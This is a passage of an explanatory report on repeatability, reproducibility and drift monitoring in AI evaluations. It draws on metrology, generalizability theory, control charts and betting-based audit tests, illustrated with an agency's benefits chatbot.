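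The size of the problem also depends on how one counts. Zhu and Zhang scored the same 100 repeated requests in three ways:

| What has to match | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The whole ranking of ten | 78% |
| The top-ranked solution | 95% |
| The order of each pair of solutions | 98.6% |

Ten solutions form 45 pairs, and swapping any two neighbours makes the whole ranking count as different. Most of the changed rankings differed only slightly, so someone who chose the measure after seeing the data could truthfully quote 98.6% and call the judge almost perfectly stable. Zhu and Zhang had already committed to the whole ranking as their measure, and they recommend choosing in advance the measure that matches how people will use the result. If a newsroom publishes only the winner, the relevant figure is agreement on the top solution.

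### Differences too small to rank

Zhu and Zhang trace the failures to three mechanisms. The earliest version of their instrument asked the model to answer A or B, with one letter standing for "correct". When they swapped the meanings of the letters, the ranking tended to reverse, with a median correlation of −0.632. The model's bias towards a letter was about as strong as its judgement of the solution. They corrected for this by asking every question both ways and averaging the results.

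After that correction, near-ties were the main problem in the campaign with four solutions. The probabilities changed little between repeats, by a median of 0.0067. But the probabilities of the two closest solutions to a problem typically differed by only 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, about twenty million times less. In about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were either all right or all wrong, so there was little to rank.

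The remaining mechanism, which the 100 repeated requests exposed, is that a shared server can return different output for identical input. Ranking magnifies this variation, because a small change in a score swaps two solutions when their scores are close.

Chemists have long had a name for the underlying limit. The detection limit is the smallest amount of a substance that a laboratory can tell apart from none at all, given the noise of its instrument. The same reasoning applies to comparisons: an instrument cannot rank two things that differ by less than its own noise. Take the kitchen scale, whose readings scatter by 1.58 g, and two bags of flour that differ by 0.1 g. Weighing each bag once is little better than tossing a coin. Averaging helps, but the cook would need

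n ≈ 2 × (1.96 × 1.58 / 0.1)² ≈ 1,900

weighings of each bag to detect the difference with the usual 95% confidence. If the bags weigh exactly the same, no number of weighings will show which is heavier.

This is why Zhu and Zhang could not fix the instrument with more data. They simulated a design that replaced each probability with the average of many yes-or-no answers. With 500 answers per measurement, the design would have needed 748,000 calls to the model, and the median correlation was still only 0.57. None of the 500 simulated repetitions passed the 0.90 threshold. In 12 of the 32 groups, at least two solutions were exactly tied, which more sampling can't resolve.

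The researchers note that they created the near-ties themselves. The model that wrote the solutions was right 78% of the time, so few problems had both right and wrong solutions. A judge may do far better when comparing a good answer with a bad one. The researchers tested this in a follow-up with 3,060 comparisons between a correct solution and one containing a deliberate mistake. The judge preferred the correct solution between 76% and 99% of the time, depending on the size of the mistake. But the kind of mistake mattered more than its size, and for one kind, the judge preferred the incorrect solution most of the time when the error was large. The judge could usually identify the correct solution, but its rankings did not indicate how wrong a solution was.

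The near-ties limit how far the 0.400 can be generalized to other AI judges. Zhu and Zhang still made a design mistake by setting a pass mark without knowing how far apart their solutions were, and they don't claim that the near-ties excuse it.

### Other days, other suppliers and a private server

Zhu and Zhang at first blamed the changed rankings on something that had happened overnight. To check, they sent the same 100 requests five times a day on two days. Median agreement on the whole ranking was 80.5% within a day and 80.0% across days, so waiting overnight made little difference. Five further days gave 81.5% within a day and 81.0% across days, although the rankings were less steady on one of those days, with no sign beforehand that they would be. The rankings varied within a single afternoon, which is a separate problem from gradual change over months.

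They then sent the requests to models from four suppliers, and separately to a model on a server of their own with vLLM's batch-invariant mode switched on:

| Where the model ran | Identical rankings |
|---|---|
| Mistral | 74.0% |
| Qwen | 77.5% |
| OpenAI | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek | 87.9% |
| Own server, otherwise idle | 98.7% |
| Own server, eight other streams of requests | 89.3% |

The figures for the suppliers don't show which model judges best, because the models differed in ability. The figures for the private server exclude badly formatted replies, and fall to 92.8% and 83.0% if those replies are counted as disagreements.

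Load on the private server raised disagreement 8.4-fold, from 1.28% to 10.75%. Other people's requests can therefore produce as much instability as the suppliers' servers had, though this doesn't prove that they caused it there. The result is surprising because batch-invariant software is meant to prevent this. Xin and colleagues found no such failure when they tested vLLM's batch-invariant mode on two other models. They used version 0.26.0, while Zhu and Zhang used version 0.11.0 on different hardware, which may explain the discrepancy. Either way, an auditor should test the mode under load and not assume that it works because it is turned on.

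### Knowing which model answered

Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, asks researchers who work with language models to write down the supplier, model, version, date and settings. Zhu and Zhang add that records differ in how much they pin down, and distinguish three levels:

- **L0**: the auditor knows only the model's name. The result describes what the service did during the test.
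- **L1**: the supplier guarantees a fixed version of the model, but the software and hardware around it can change. Anthropic's documentation warns of "minor differences in observable behavior" even then.
- **L2**: the auditor runs the model, has a digital fingerprint of the model file, and records the hardware and software. This permits the strongest claims about repeatability, provided that the auditor has tested it.

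L1 does not ensure exact repetition, though careful users would probably consider it safe. Some suppliers also return a "system fingerprint" with each answer, meant to identify the set-up that produced it. Mistral and Qwen returned none. OpenAI's took 19 different values in one day, and answers with the same fingerprint agreed no more often than answers with different ones. DeepSeek's fingerprint stayed constant while about one ranking in eight changed.

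Settings need checking too. The researchers found four cases in which a service did not treat a setting as documented, and one supplier refused temperature 0.

Zhu and Zhang draw eight design rules from their experience. The most useful is never to set a pass mark on a quantity nobody has measured. They recommend running a small pilot to measure the noise and the typical differences, then simulating how often a good and a bad instrument would pass, and only then fixing the threshold. A pilot of about 2% of their calls would have shown that neither of their pass marks was reachable. The auditor should also build test cases that really differ, leave pairs below the detection limit out of any ranking test, and prefer scores with a stated tolerance to exact matches.

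Another rule is to decide beforehand how many calls make up one measurement, and to keep all of them. In a simulation, combining five rankings into one raised exact agreement to 98%, and combining nine raised it to 99.9%. These figures are probably too high for cases where solutions are exactly tied, because the simulation treats the changes as random swaps around a settled order. The other rules are to fix the model version as far as possible, to report all of this on a standard checklist, and to write test software that stops at input it can't interpret. The researchers include the last rule because two of their own runs failed when their software let unrecognised input through.

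### Four hundred questions, asked twice

The auditors can work out what repetition does to the benefits panel. Suppose the current version of the chatbot always answers 300 of the 400 questions correctly, never gets 40 of them right, and gets the other 60 right half the time. Assume that the grader makes no mistakes. The average accuracy is

(300 + 0 + 30) / 400 = 82.5%

Two runs give different results on about 30 of the 60 unstable questions, or 7.5% of the panel, so they fail to identify the other half. Five runs would identify about 56 of the 60, since a fifty-fifty question has a 1/16 chance of giving the same result all five times.

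Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variation in such scores into a part that comes from differences between questions and a part that comes from asking the same question again. Count a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A question that the chatbot gets right with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p) under repetition, which is 0.25 for the unstable questions and 0 for all the others. Then

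variance from repetition = 60/400 × 0.25 = 0.0375

total variance = 0.825 × 0.175 = 0.1444

so repetition accounts for 26% of the total, and differences between questions for the other 0.1069. NIST has used a statistical model to make a similar split for 22 models on three benchmarks.

The split shows what the auditors gain by running the panel more often. If they care only about these 400 questions, repetition is the only source of noise, and the score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of

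√(0.0375 / 400) ≈ 0.97 percentage points

The difference between two runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single run, or 1.37 points. Doubling that gives about 2.7 points, which is roughly the panel's detection limit for a change between two single runs. If the supplier updates the model and the score rises from 82.5% to 84%, the rise may be only run-to-run variation. Averaging ten runs before the update and ten after it would bring the limit below one point.

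Averaging helps less if the 400 questions are a sample of the thousands that claimants might ask. The standard error is then √(0.1444/400), or 1.9 points. Repeating the questions endlessly would only reduce it to 1.6, because the choice of questions still adds uncertainty. To reduce it further, the auditors need more questions. Wang found that when researchers compare two models on the same questions, variation between runs is usually the larger source of noise, because much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. Averaging repeated runs then makes smaller differences between the models detectable.

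### One claimant, one answer

A manager at the agency might object that variation between runs doesn't matter as long as the average is good. The score is close to 82.5% on every run, and for each claimant who gets an unlucky answer, another gets a lucky one.

The objection is right about the number of people misled. Suppose another chatbot always answers 330 of the questions correctly and always gets the other 70 wrong. If claimants ask all the questions equally often, both chatbots mislead 17.5% of them. Temperature 0 and batch-invariant software could make the unstable chatbot perform like the stable one, if it happened to settle on the right answer to half of its 60 unstable questions. Its repeatability would then be perfect, but it would still mislead 17.5% of claimants.

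But a claimant usually asks once. If the single parent's question about help with the rent is one of the 60, the parent has an even chance of getting the wrong answer and may not apply. A neighbour in identical circumstances may get the opposite answer on the same day, which a public agency would find hard to defend. Complaints also become harder to investigate, because a caseworker who retypes the parent's question will see a correct answer half the time and may conclude that the parent misunderstood.

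NIST's guidance on AI risk supports the claimant here. It defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure", as researchers at Princeton noted in a comment to the agency. The system doesn't meet that definition on the 60 unstable questions, although they add 30 correct answers to every score.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against forcing models to be deterministic, and that view has some merit for an audit. The variation shows which questions the chatbot is unsure of, and a deterministic setting would hide this without making the answers better. The auditors could run the panel several times and report that the chatbot is right 82.5% of the time on average but gives the right answer every time to only 75% of the questions. They could also give the agency the list of unstable questions, so it can pass those to a caseworker until someone fixes them.

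## Reproducibility: other wordings, testers and laboratories

When the auditors repeated the benefits panel, they kept the wording, the settings and the grader the same. Another team would probably phrase the questions differently and use another grader, and could get a different score without making a mistake. Factories have the same problem when a different worker or calliper measures a part, and they have a standard way to measure how serious it is.

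### Ten pins and two workers

A gauge repeatability and reproducibility study tests a measuring tool together with the people who use it. In a common small design, two workers each measure the same ten parts twice. An analyst then splits the variance of the 40 readings:

σ²(total) = σ²(parts) + σ²(operators) + σ²(parts × operators) + σ²(repetition)

Suppose the parts are steel pins. The parts term is the variation in the pins' true lengths. The operators term is large if one worker squeezes the calliper harder and gets a shorter length for every pin. The interaction term, parts × operators, covers disagreement about particular pins, perhaps because the workers treat rough ends differently. The repetition term is the variation when one worker measures the same pin repeatedly. Every term except the parts term is measurement variance.

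With lengths in hundredths of a millimetre, the result might be

25 = 24 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4

The measurement variance is 1, so its standard deviation is also 1. The standard deviation of all the readings is 5, which makes the ratio 20%. By the usual rule of thumb, a ratio below 10% is good and one above 30% is unacceptable. Whether a ratio in between is acceptable depends on what the measurement is for. These are ratios of standard deviations, so the 30% limit corresponds to 9% of the total variance.

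Engineers also compare the measurement spread, usually taken as six standard deviations, with the tolerance, which is the range of lengths the customer accepts. If the tolerance is 1 mm wide, the calliper's spread of 0.06 mm is 6% of it. The calliper is therefore good enough for rejecting faulty pins, though only marginal for sorting pins by length.

In an AI audit, questions take the place of parts. Wordings, settings, graders and interfaces take the place of operators, and repetition means sending the same request again. An important difference is that a factory wants to tell its pins apart, while an auditor usually wants an average over all the questions. Adding questions doesn't remove the effect of a wording on that average. A wording that lowers the chatbot's score by four points will still lower it by about four points on ten thousand questions, just as a worker who reads 0.02 mm short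 will do so on ten thousand pins.

### The same method for exams

Educational testers worked on this problem because a pupil's mark depends on who marks the essay and which questions are asked. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues described their solution, generalizability theory, in a 1972 book. It splits the variance as a gauge study does, but allows several kinds of "operator", called facets, at once. The tester must state which conditions count as interchangeable, and then calculates how consistent a score would be across them.

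Kishore's (2026) tutorial, *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, applies the theory to AI graders. In its example, 120 learners of English each write to a professor to ask for more time on an assignment. Three AI models grade every request for appropriateness from 0 to 5, using four wordings of the same instructions and five runs of each combination, giving 7,200 scores. The scores are simulated, so they show how the method works but not how large these effects are in real models.

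| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real differences between requests | 1.089 | 67.5% |
| Some models are stricter overall | 0.077 | 4.8% |
| Some wordings are stricter overall | 0.053 | 3.3% |
| A wording is stricter with one model than another | 0.009 | 0.5% |
| Models disagree about particular requests | 0.154 | 9.5% |
| Wordings change the scores of particular requests | 0.052 | 3.2% |
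| Wording and model together change particular scores | 0.072 | 4.5% |
| Repeated runs and anything unexplained | 0.108 | 6.7% |

If the scores only have to put the requests in order, general strictness does no harm. With q wordings, m models and r runs of each combination, the error variance is then

0.052/q + 0.154/m + 0.072/(q × m) + 0.108/(q × m × r)

One wording, one model and one run give 0.386. The generalizability coefficient is the real variance divided by the real variance plus the error:

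1.089 / (1.089 + 0.386) ≈ 0.74

If the level of the score matters, as it does with a pass mark, the three strictness terms also count as error. The result is called the dependability coefficient, and here it is 0.67.

| Wordings × models × runs | Calls per request | Generalizability | Dependability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
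| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The five runs of a single set-up agree at about 0.93, which would satisfy someone who compared only those runs. Repeating that set-up five times barely improves the coefficients, while four calls spread over two wordings and two models improve them much more.

These estimates can be very rough. With only three models, the 95% interval for the models' strictness runs from 0.020 to 4.136. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings, which are easy to write, and asks two experts to confirm that they are equivalent. Good models are harder to find, so an auditor may prefer to treat these three as the instrument. The coefficient for the 4 × 3 × 1 design then rises from 0.93 to 0.98 but applies only to that panel of graders.

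In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) did a similar analysis on real models. In one test, three AI judges decided whether each of 141 answers to prompts from a safety benchmark was safe. The answers came from Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and two other models. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreement about particular answers for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5% by itself, but its different effects on different judges accounted for 12.4%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, but would require nine times as many judgments. Using five wordings, three judges and eight runs would cut it by only another 5% and require 120 times as many judgments.

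Messing also shows that a large sample can mislead when it comes from a single set-up. With 100 comparisons between chatbot answers, a 95% interval based on one judge and one wording was wide enough to contain the average over all judges and wordings reasonably often. With 2,000 comparisons, the interval had narrowed around the wrong value and contained that average only 78% of the time.

Software settings can have the same effect. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, an agent's score depends partly on the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. The published intervals include only the variation between repeated runs, and they do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking. When Messing added the variation between six harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

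### How much wording still matters

The most alarming figures about prompt wording come from studies of older models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews this work, including a 2024 result in which the scores of Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023, differed by 45 points between the best and worst prompts. Another 2024 study, of 20 models on 39 tasks, found that paraphrases changed the models' ranking as well as their scores.

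Recent results on the effect of wording vary widely, partly because researchers reword different things. Messing changed only the instructions around the multiple-choice questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test. Average scores under four wordings ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%. A fifth wording didn't ask for a letter as the answer, and many answers were cut off before the model reached a choice. Messing excluded that wording because it wasn't equivalent to the others. Including it and counting the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%, so deciding which wordings are equivalent can matter more than any later calculation.

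Rewording the questions themselves has a much larger effect. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to rewrite problems from three benchmarks, for example by making them more polite, adding a fictional chef or reordering the information. Another model discarded any version whose answer had changed, which left about 20 versions per problem. Eight open models then answered each version once. Phi-4 got 93.4% of the original school mathematics problems right. It solved 99.2% of the problems in at least one version, but only 38.2% in every rewording.

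The 38.2% is easy to misread as Phi-4's accuracy under an unlucky wording. A model that gets each version right 95% of the time, independently, would get all of 20 versions right with a probability of

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

The figure therefore depends heavily on the number of versions. Some of the changes may also be ordinary repetition noise, because temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers. When Thakur and colleagues had other models do the writing, checking and grading, the average share of problems lost to at least one rewording fell from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%. The ranking of the models by fragility hardly changed, so it is more trustworthy than the percentages. The researchers did not measure whether people would agree that the versions were equivalent.

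Their paper also reports that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain. Much of this difference arises because a model that already gets 93.4% right can gain at most 6.6 points. The finding is still a useful warning, because people are most likely to rely on high scores. The eight models are small by current standards, and the effect may be weaker in the largest models.

Newer models' scores also change with the wording of the prompt, at least on open-ended tasks. *AlienBench* (2026) scores the novelty of creatures that models invent for another planet. With ten answers per prompt, Mistral Large 4 averaged 5.16 on the original wording and between 5.27 and 7.97 on five rewordings. One rewording added that the creature had "evolved" on the planet, which arguably makes it a slightly different task.

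There seems to be no rule for choosing a reliable wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 prompts for AI graders on six features, such as whether the prompt calls the model an expert or gives it a direct command. None of the features consistently improved agreement between models. Until someone finds one that does, auditors have to test several wordings. Lin treats this as a basic requirement for a reliable instrument. The wordings are like parallel forms of an exam, which contain different questions but should give a pupil the same mark.

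### Four versions of the benefits panel

Suppose the auditors write three more versions of every question on the benefits panel, and caseworkers confirm that the reference answers still apply. The chatbot scores 82.5%, 78%, 85% and 74.5% on the four versions. The average is 80%, and the standard deviation is

√((2.5² + 2² + 5² + 5.5²) / 3) ≈ 4.7 percentage points

Repeated runs of one version differ by only about 1 point. The variance between versions is 22 squared points, of which repetition accounts for about 1 and wording accounts for the rest.

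The auditors can now make several claims, with very different ranges:

| What the score describes | Score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| The original wording | 82.5% | ± 1.9 points |
| The average of these four wordings | 80% | ± 1.0 point |
| The average over equivalent wordings in general | 80% | ± 7.4 points |

The first two ranges include only run-to-run variation. For the last range, the standard error is 4.7/√4, or about 2.3 points. The multiplier is 3.2 instead of the usual 2 because there are only four wordings. None of the ranges includes variation from the choice of the 400 questions.

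If the auditors ran the original wording a hundred times, they could report 82.5% ± 0.2 points. This would be correct for that wording, but the range would exclude the chatbot's 80% average across all four wordings. Testing ten wordings once each would take a tenth of the calls and, with the same scatter, would narrow the widest range from 7.4 to about 3.3 points.

Keeping to one wording is sensible when the auditors only want to know whether an update has changed the chatbot. As long as the update doesn't change how sensitive the chatbot is to wording, the effect of the wording largely cancels out of the comparison. But if their chatbot scores 82.5% on one wording and another agency's scores 78% on a different one, the auditors can't conclude that theirs is better.

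Weighting the four versions equally is also a choice. If the 74.5% version is the one that reads like a real claimant's message, 74.5% is probably closer to what people experience, and the agency should improve the chatbot's handling of such messages before worrying about the average. The auditors need to set the wordings and their weights before seeing any scores. Otherwise a supplier who wants to meet an 80% target could choose the version that scores 85%. Messing estimated how much a developer gains on a public ranking by privately testing 27 variants of a model and publishing only the best. The gain was 56 rating points when a single AI judge with one wording decided the comparisons, and 32 points with an average over three judges and five wordings.

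### Voting advice through two interfaces

Testers and companies sometimes disagree about whether a test used the right interface. In January 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers and others asked five AI models common election questions and rated half of the answers inaccurate. They reached the models through developer interfaces, which programmers use to build a model into their own software.

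The organisers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that these interfaces don't always give the same answers as the public websites. A Meta spokesman called the findings "meaningless" because they did not exactly match what a person would normally see (Fortune, 2024).

Meta had a point about the measurand. A voter who types a question into a website uses a system that may include a web search, hidden instructions and safeguards, and a test without them measures a different system. But this kind of objection is a claim about the size of the interface effect, which anyone with access to both interfaces can measure. The testers would run a gauge study with the two interfaces as operators, sending every question through both on the same day, several times each, and using the same graders for all the answers.

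Whether such a comparison settles the dispute depends on the number of questions. Suppose the testers put 100 questions to one chatbot through each interface and a third of the answers are wrong. If the questions are different each time, the difference between the two error rates has a standard error of

√(2 × 1/3 × 2/3 / 100) ≈ 6.7 percentage points

so a real difference of ten points could easily go unnoticed. Using the same questions on both sides usually makes the comparison sharper. Even if the website turned out to be much better, the result for the developer interface would still matter to people who use other companies' apps built on it.

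The definition of a bad answer can make as much difference as the interface. In ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box US elections* (September 2026), 29% of answers to generic questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. Without the incomplete and unclear answers, the figure falls to 12%, so two testers could report rates that differ by more than a factor of two from the same answers.

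### Comparing laboratories

Chemists check reproducibility with a round-robin test. An organiser divides one well-mixed sample, sends a portion to each laboratory and collects the results. The analysis is again that of the gauge study, with laboratories as operators:

reproducibility variance = variance between laboratories + repeatability variance

If each laboratory gets nearly the same result every time but the laboratories disagree with each other, they probably differ in equipment, method or training. Laboratories also use interlaboratory tests to check their own work, which is one element of accreditation.

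For the benefits chatbot, the organiser could send each laboratory the 400 questions, the reference answers and the grading instructions. The organiser could also send every laboratory the same stored answers to grade, which would show how much of any disagreement comes from the graders. Sending the "sample" is harder than in chemistry, because two laboratories that request the same model by name may get different versions of it or different software around it.

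Governments have begun testing AI systems jointly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) brings together institutes from nine countries and the European Union. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found three published exercises, the most recent in July 2025. The first was a pilot by the United States, Britain and Singapore in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, covered languages and cybersecurity. The third tested AI agents, and the United States did not take part.

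Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe the exercise on agents, whose main purpose was to learn about test methods. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, two models acted as agents in English and eight other languages, including Hindi, Japanese and Kiswahili. Two further models judged whether each agent had behaved safely, and people then reviewed the cases. The measure of the judges was

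discrepancy rate = cases where person and AI judge disagree / all cases the person could assess

This was more a collaboration between laboratories than a comparison of them. Singapore ran the main tests for everyone, while the other institutes mostly translated tasks and reviewed results in their own languages. A difference between Korean and French scores could therefore come from the model, the translation or the reviewers. The reviewers could also see the AI judges' verdicts, which probably made them agree with the judges more often.

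The institutes learned from the exercises how to keep conditions more equal. After the second, they began translating the agents' and judges' instructions as well as the tasks, and they used two AI judges instead of one. For the third, they wrote the agents' simulated tools by hand, because some datasets used a language model to generate the tools' responses and its output varied from run to run. Translating the tools took more discussion than translating the tasks, since programmers in different countries write code differently. The institutes decided to follow local practice where they could, which makes each test more realistic but the results less comparable across languages.

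In July 2026 the network published its first guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), for outside organisations that run automated tests of language models. It recommends using the same scoring criteria and graders in every comparison, but gives evaluators more freedom in how they obtain the answers. They should hold the settings constant when testing whether one prompt works better than another. When testing the most a model can do, they may adapt the prompt to each model, provided they use separate questions for the final score. The benefits auditors want to know what ordinary claimants get, which a prompt tuned for the best result would not show.

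Much of the guidance would help a second laboratory repeat a test. It advises evaluators to run several trials per question, report uncertainty, and keep full logs of the model and any AI judge. It also advises them to record the model version, the company serving it, the prompts and the settings. Because the same model can perform differently when served by different companies, NAAIMES advises doing a small trial run first to see whether the results roughly match published ones.

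The guidance sets no limit on how far two laboratories' results may differ, and it does not cover testing agents or interpreting results. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that the members will turn to agents next. They have also agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models. They had not settled how to do so when AISI summarised their earlier discussions, but Singapore's institute has since published advice on building realistic test environments.

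## Stability: noticing when a system has changed

The agency's auditors test the benefits chatbot in January, but the agency may use it for years. Suppose the panel score averages 82.5% all winter and then comes out at 78.5% one week in June. The auditors have to work out whether the drop is more than run-to-run noise and, if it is, whether the chatbot or something else has changed.

### Four causes and how to separate them

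The supplier may have replaced or retrained the model. The serving infrastructure may have changed, for example because new software splits requests between servers differently. Claimants may be asking different questions, perhaps because a large employer has closed. Or the grader may have changed, which can easily happen if it is a rented AI model.

The auditors can distinguish most of these causes with three checks. They can resend the frozen panel of 400 questions with the same settings, regrade the stored answers from January, and compare this month's live questions with a sample from the winter.

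| What changed | Frozen panel score | January's answers, graded again | Live questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Changes | Same | Same |
| The serving infrastructure | Changes | Same | Same |
| Users or their questions | Same | Same | Different |
| The grader | Changes | Changes | Same |

If the grader marked 330 of January's answers right in January but marks only 314 of them right in June, the change in its marking accounts for the whole fall from 82.5% to 78.5%. An AI grader's marks can also vary within a day, so the auditors first need to know how much the marks normally vary.

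A frozen panel can't show a change in the users. If people with irregular pay grew from 30% to 60% of users, accuracy for real users would fall from 87.5% to 80% at the earlier rates (95% for people with steady pay and 70% for people with irregular pay), but the panel score would stay the same. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, add that users also change their behaviour in response to a system's output, which is one of their reasons for auditing throughout a system's life and not only before launch.

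The table has identical rows for the model and the infrastructure, and outsiders often can't tell the two apart. If the model's files are public, auditors can run their own copy and compare. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for this comparison, meant to catch suppliers who quietly serve a compressed or altered version. If the model is private, auditors have to ask the supplier.

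The agency should also check for changes of its own. Someone may have edited the chatbot's hidden instructions, or the benefit rules may have changed in April. If the rules changed, the panel needs new reference answers and a new baseline.

### The control chart

Before looking for a cause, the auditors need a rule for deciding when a score is unusual. Factories have used one for about a century. Walter Shewhart, who pioneered statistical quality control in the 1920s, distinguished common causes, which make any stable process vary a little, from special causes, which come from outside it. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that an engineer first uses past data to learn how much the process normally varies, then checks new data against limits based on that variation.

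For the benefits panel, the steps are:

1. Run the panel about twenty times over several weeks in which nobody knows of any change.
2. Calculate the average, 82.5%, and the standard deviation between runs, 0.97 points.
3. Draw a central line at the average and control limits three standard deviations on either side of it.
4. Run the panel every week and plot the score.
5. If a score falls outside the limits, run the panel again and then start looking for a cause.

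The limits are

82.5 ± 3 × 0.97 = 79.6% and 85.4%

June's 78.5% is well below the lower limit, so it sets off the alarm. The standard deviation is uncertain by about 16% because it comes from only twenty baseline runs, so the auditors should recalculate the limits as they collect more data from the stable period.

Choosing the wrong standard deviation would ruin the chart. The 1.9-point sampling error, which includes the luck of drawing easy or hard questions, would give limits of

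82.5 ± 3 × 1.9 = 76.8% and 88.2%

and the fall to 78.5% would go unnoticed. The frozen panel has the same questions every week, so the luck of the draw can't explain a change.

The chart is good at catching large changes but slow to catch small ones. If the chatbot's true accuracy on the panel drops to 78.5%, each weekly run has about an 87% chance of falling below the limit. If it drops only to 81%, the chance is about 7%, so the auditors would wait 14 weeks on average for an alarm.

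A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, one of the methods in NIST's engineering handbook *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, finds small changes sooner. Each week the auditors subtract the measured accuracy from 82.5%, take off an allowance of half a point, and add the result to a running total that can't go below zero. If the true accuracy is 81%, the total grows by about one point a week. An alarm set at five points would go off after about six weeks on average, without more false alarms than the ordinary chart.

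### The cost of looking often

Even when nothing has changed, some scores will fall outside the limits by chance. According to notes from Auburn University, this happens with 0.27% of points if the scores follow a normal distribution, and the rate is so low because false alarms disrupt production. At one point a week, that is one false alarm about every seven years.

An auditor who instead tests for a change every week at the familiar 5% level will have a much noisier year. For 52 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

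1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

compared with

1 − 0.9973⁵² ≈ 13%

for three-sigma limits. The 5% rule would produce two or three false alarms a year, and staff who have investigated several of them for nothing may not hurry when a real one comes. Even three-sigma limits become noisy if there are enough charts. If the agency keeps separate charts for ten benefits and they behave independently, the chance of a false alarm somewhere during the year rises to about 75%. Some people therefore recommend wider limits as the number of points grows, as SPC for Excel's *Three Sigma Limits and Control Charts* reports, but wider limits also delay real alarms.

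The problem is worse if an auditor keeps adding questions to one test and checks the result after each. An ordinary p-value is valid only if the auditor fixed the number of questions in advance. An auditor who keeps adding questions until the p-value drops below 0.05, with no limit on how many, will eventually find fault with a chatbot that has nothing wrong with it.

### Tests that an auditor can stop at any time

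Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, avoid this problem by treating evidence as winnings from a series of bets. Suppose the agency claims that the chatbot is right at least 80% of the time for every sizeable group of claimants. An auditor who suspects that it does worse for people with irregular pay starts with an imaginary £1 and bets that the true figure is 60%. Each wrong answer multiplies the money by

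0.40 / 0.20 = 2

and each right answer multiplies it by

0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75

If the chatbot is right exactly 80% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, so the auditor can't expect to gain anything. If the chatbot does better than that, the auditor can expect to lose. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching £20 to one in twenty, however long the auditor plays. If 7 of the first 13 answers are wrong, the auditor has

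2⁷ × 0.75⁶ ≈ £22.80

and can stop and reject the agency's claim, with a false-alarm risk of at most 5%. For a risk of α, the auditor stops at 1/α. The auditor can look after every answer, and can use earlier answers to decide which group to test next.

This way, an auditor can prove that a chatbot fails some group, but finding no failure doesn't prove that there is none. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a second bet, against the auditor, to test the hypothesis that the auditor's search will settle on a failing group within a set budget of questions. If the answers after the budget runs out are good enough, the test rejects the hypothesis and the system passes. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully reject it sooner, so an audit can end early only if the system fails.

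The first experiment simulated a system's results on 448 graduate-level science questions. The system had to reach 85% in every group that made up at least 5% of the questions, and some versions of it were weak in chemistry. An automated auditor that used each result to choose the next questions found the weakness far more often than auditors with fixed plans, which often passed systems that had a weak group. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could finish in 15 to 25 questions. When there was no weak group, none of the methods reported one.

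The other experiment used real data from a language model that extracts information about patients' housing, drug use and social support from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories, and 11 of the 28 categories were below the 83% threshold. The automated auditor wasn't told which ones, but it learned to concentrate on them. The method that worked best in both experiments adjusts its bet as results come in and divides its money among bets that start at different times, because an auditor may need a while to find the weak group.

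The guarantee against false accusations holds for any auditor, even an incompetent one. The value of a pass depends on how well the auditor searches, and the researchers warn that people may mistake a weak auditor's pass for proof that the system is robust.

This test is designed to find weak groups, not changes over time. Some of the same researchers have since adapted the betting idea to detect change in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026). Their method starts with a sample of conversations from before any change. As new conversations arrive, the software bets on how they might differ, for example by being longer, and wins money if they score higher on that feature than the old sample. The alarm threshold sets how often false alarms occur, so a threshold of 1,000 should keep them at least 1,000 conversations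 apart on average. The proof requires a large initial sample, but 30 examples were enough in the experiments. On three real datasets, monitors that updated their bets detected changes sooner than those with a fixed bet.

This would suit the agency's comparison of live questions, since nobody knows beforehand how claimants' questions will change.

### Changes that nobody announced

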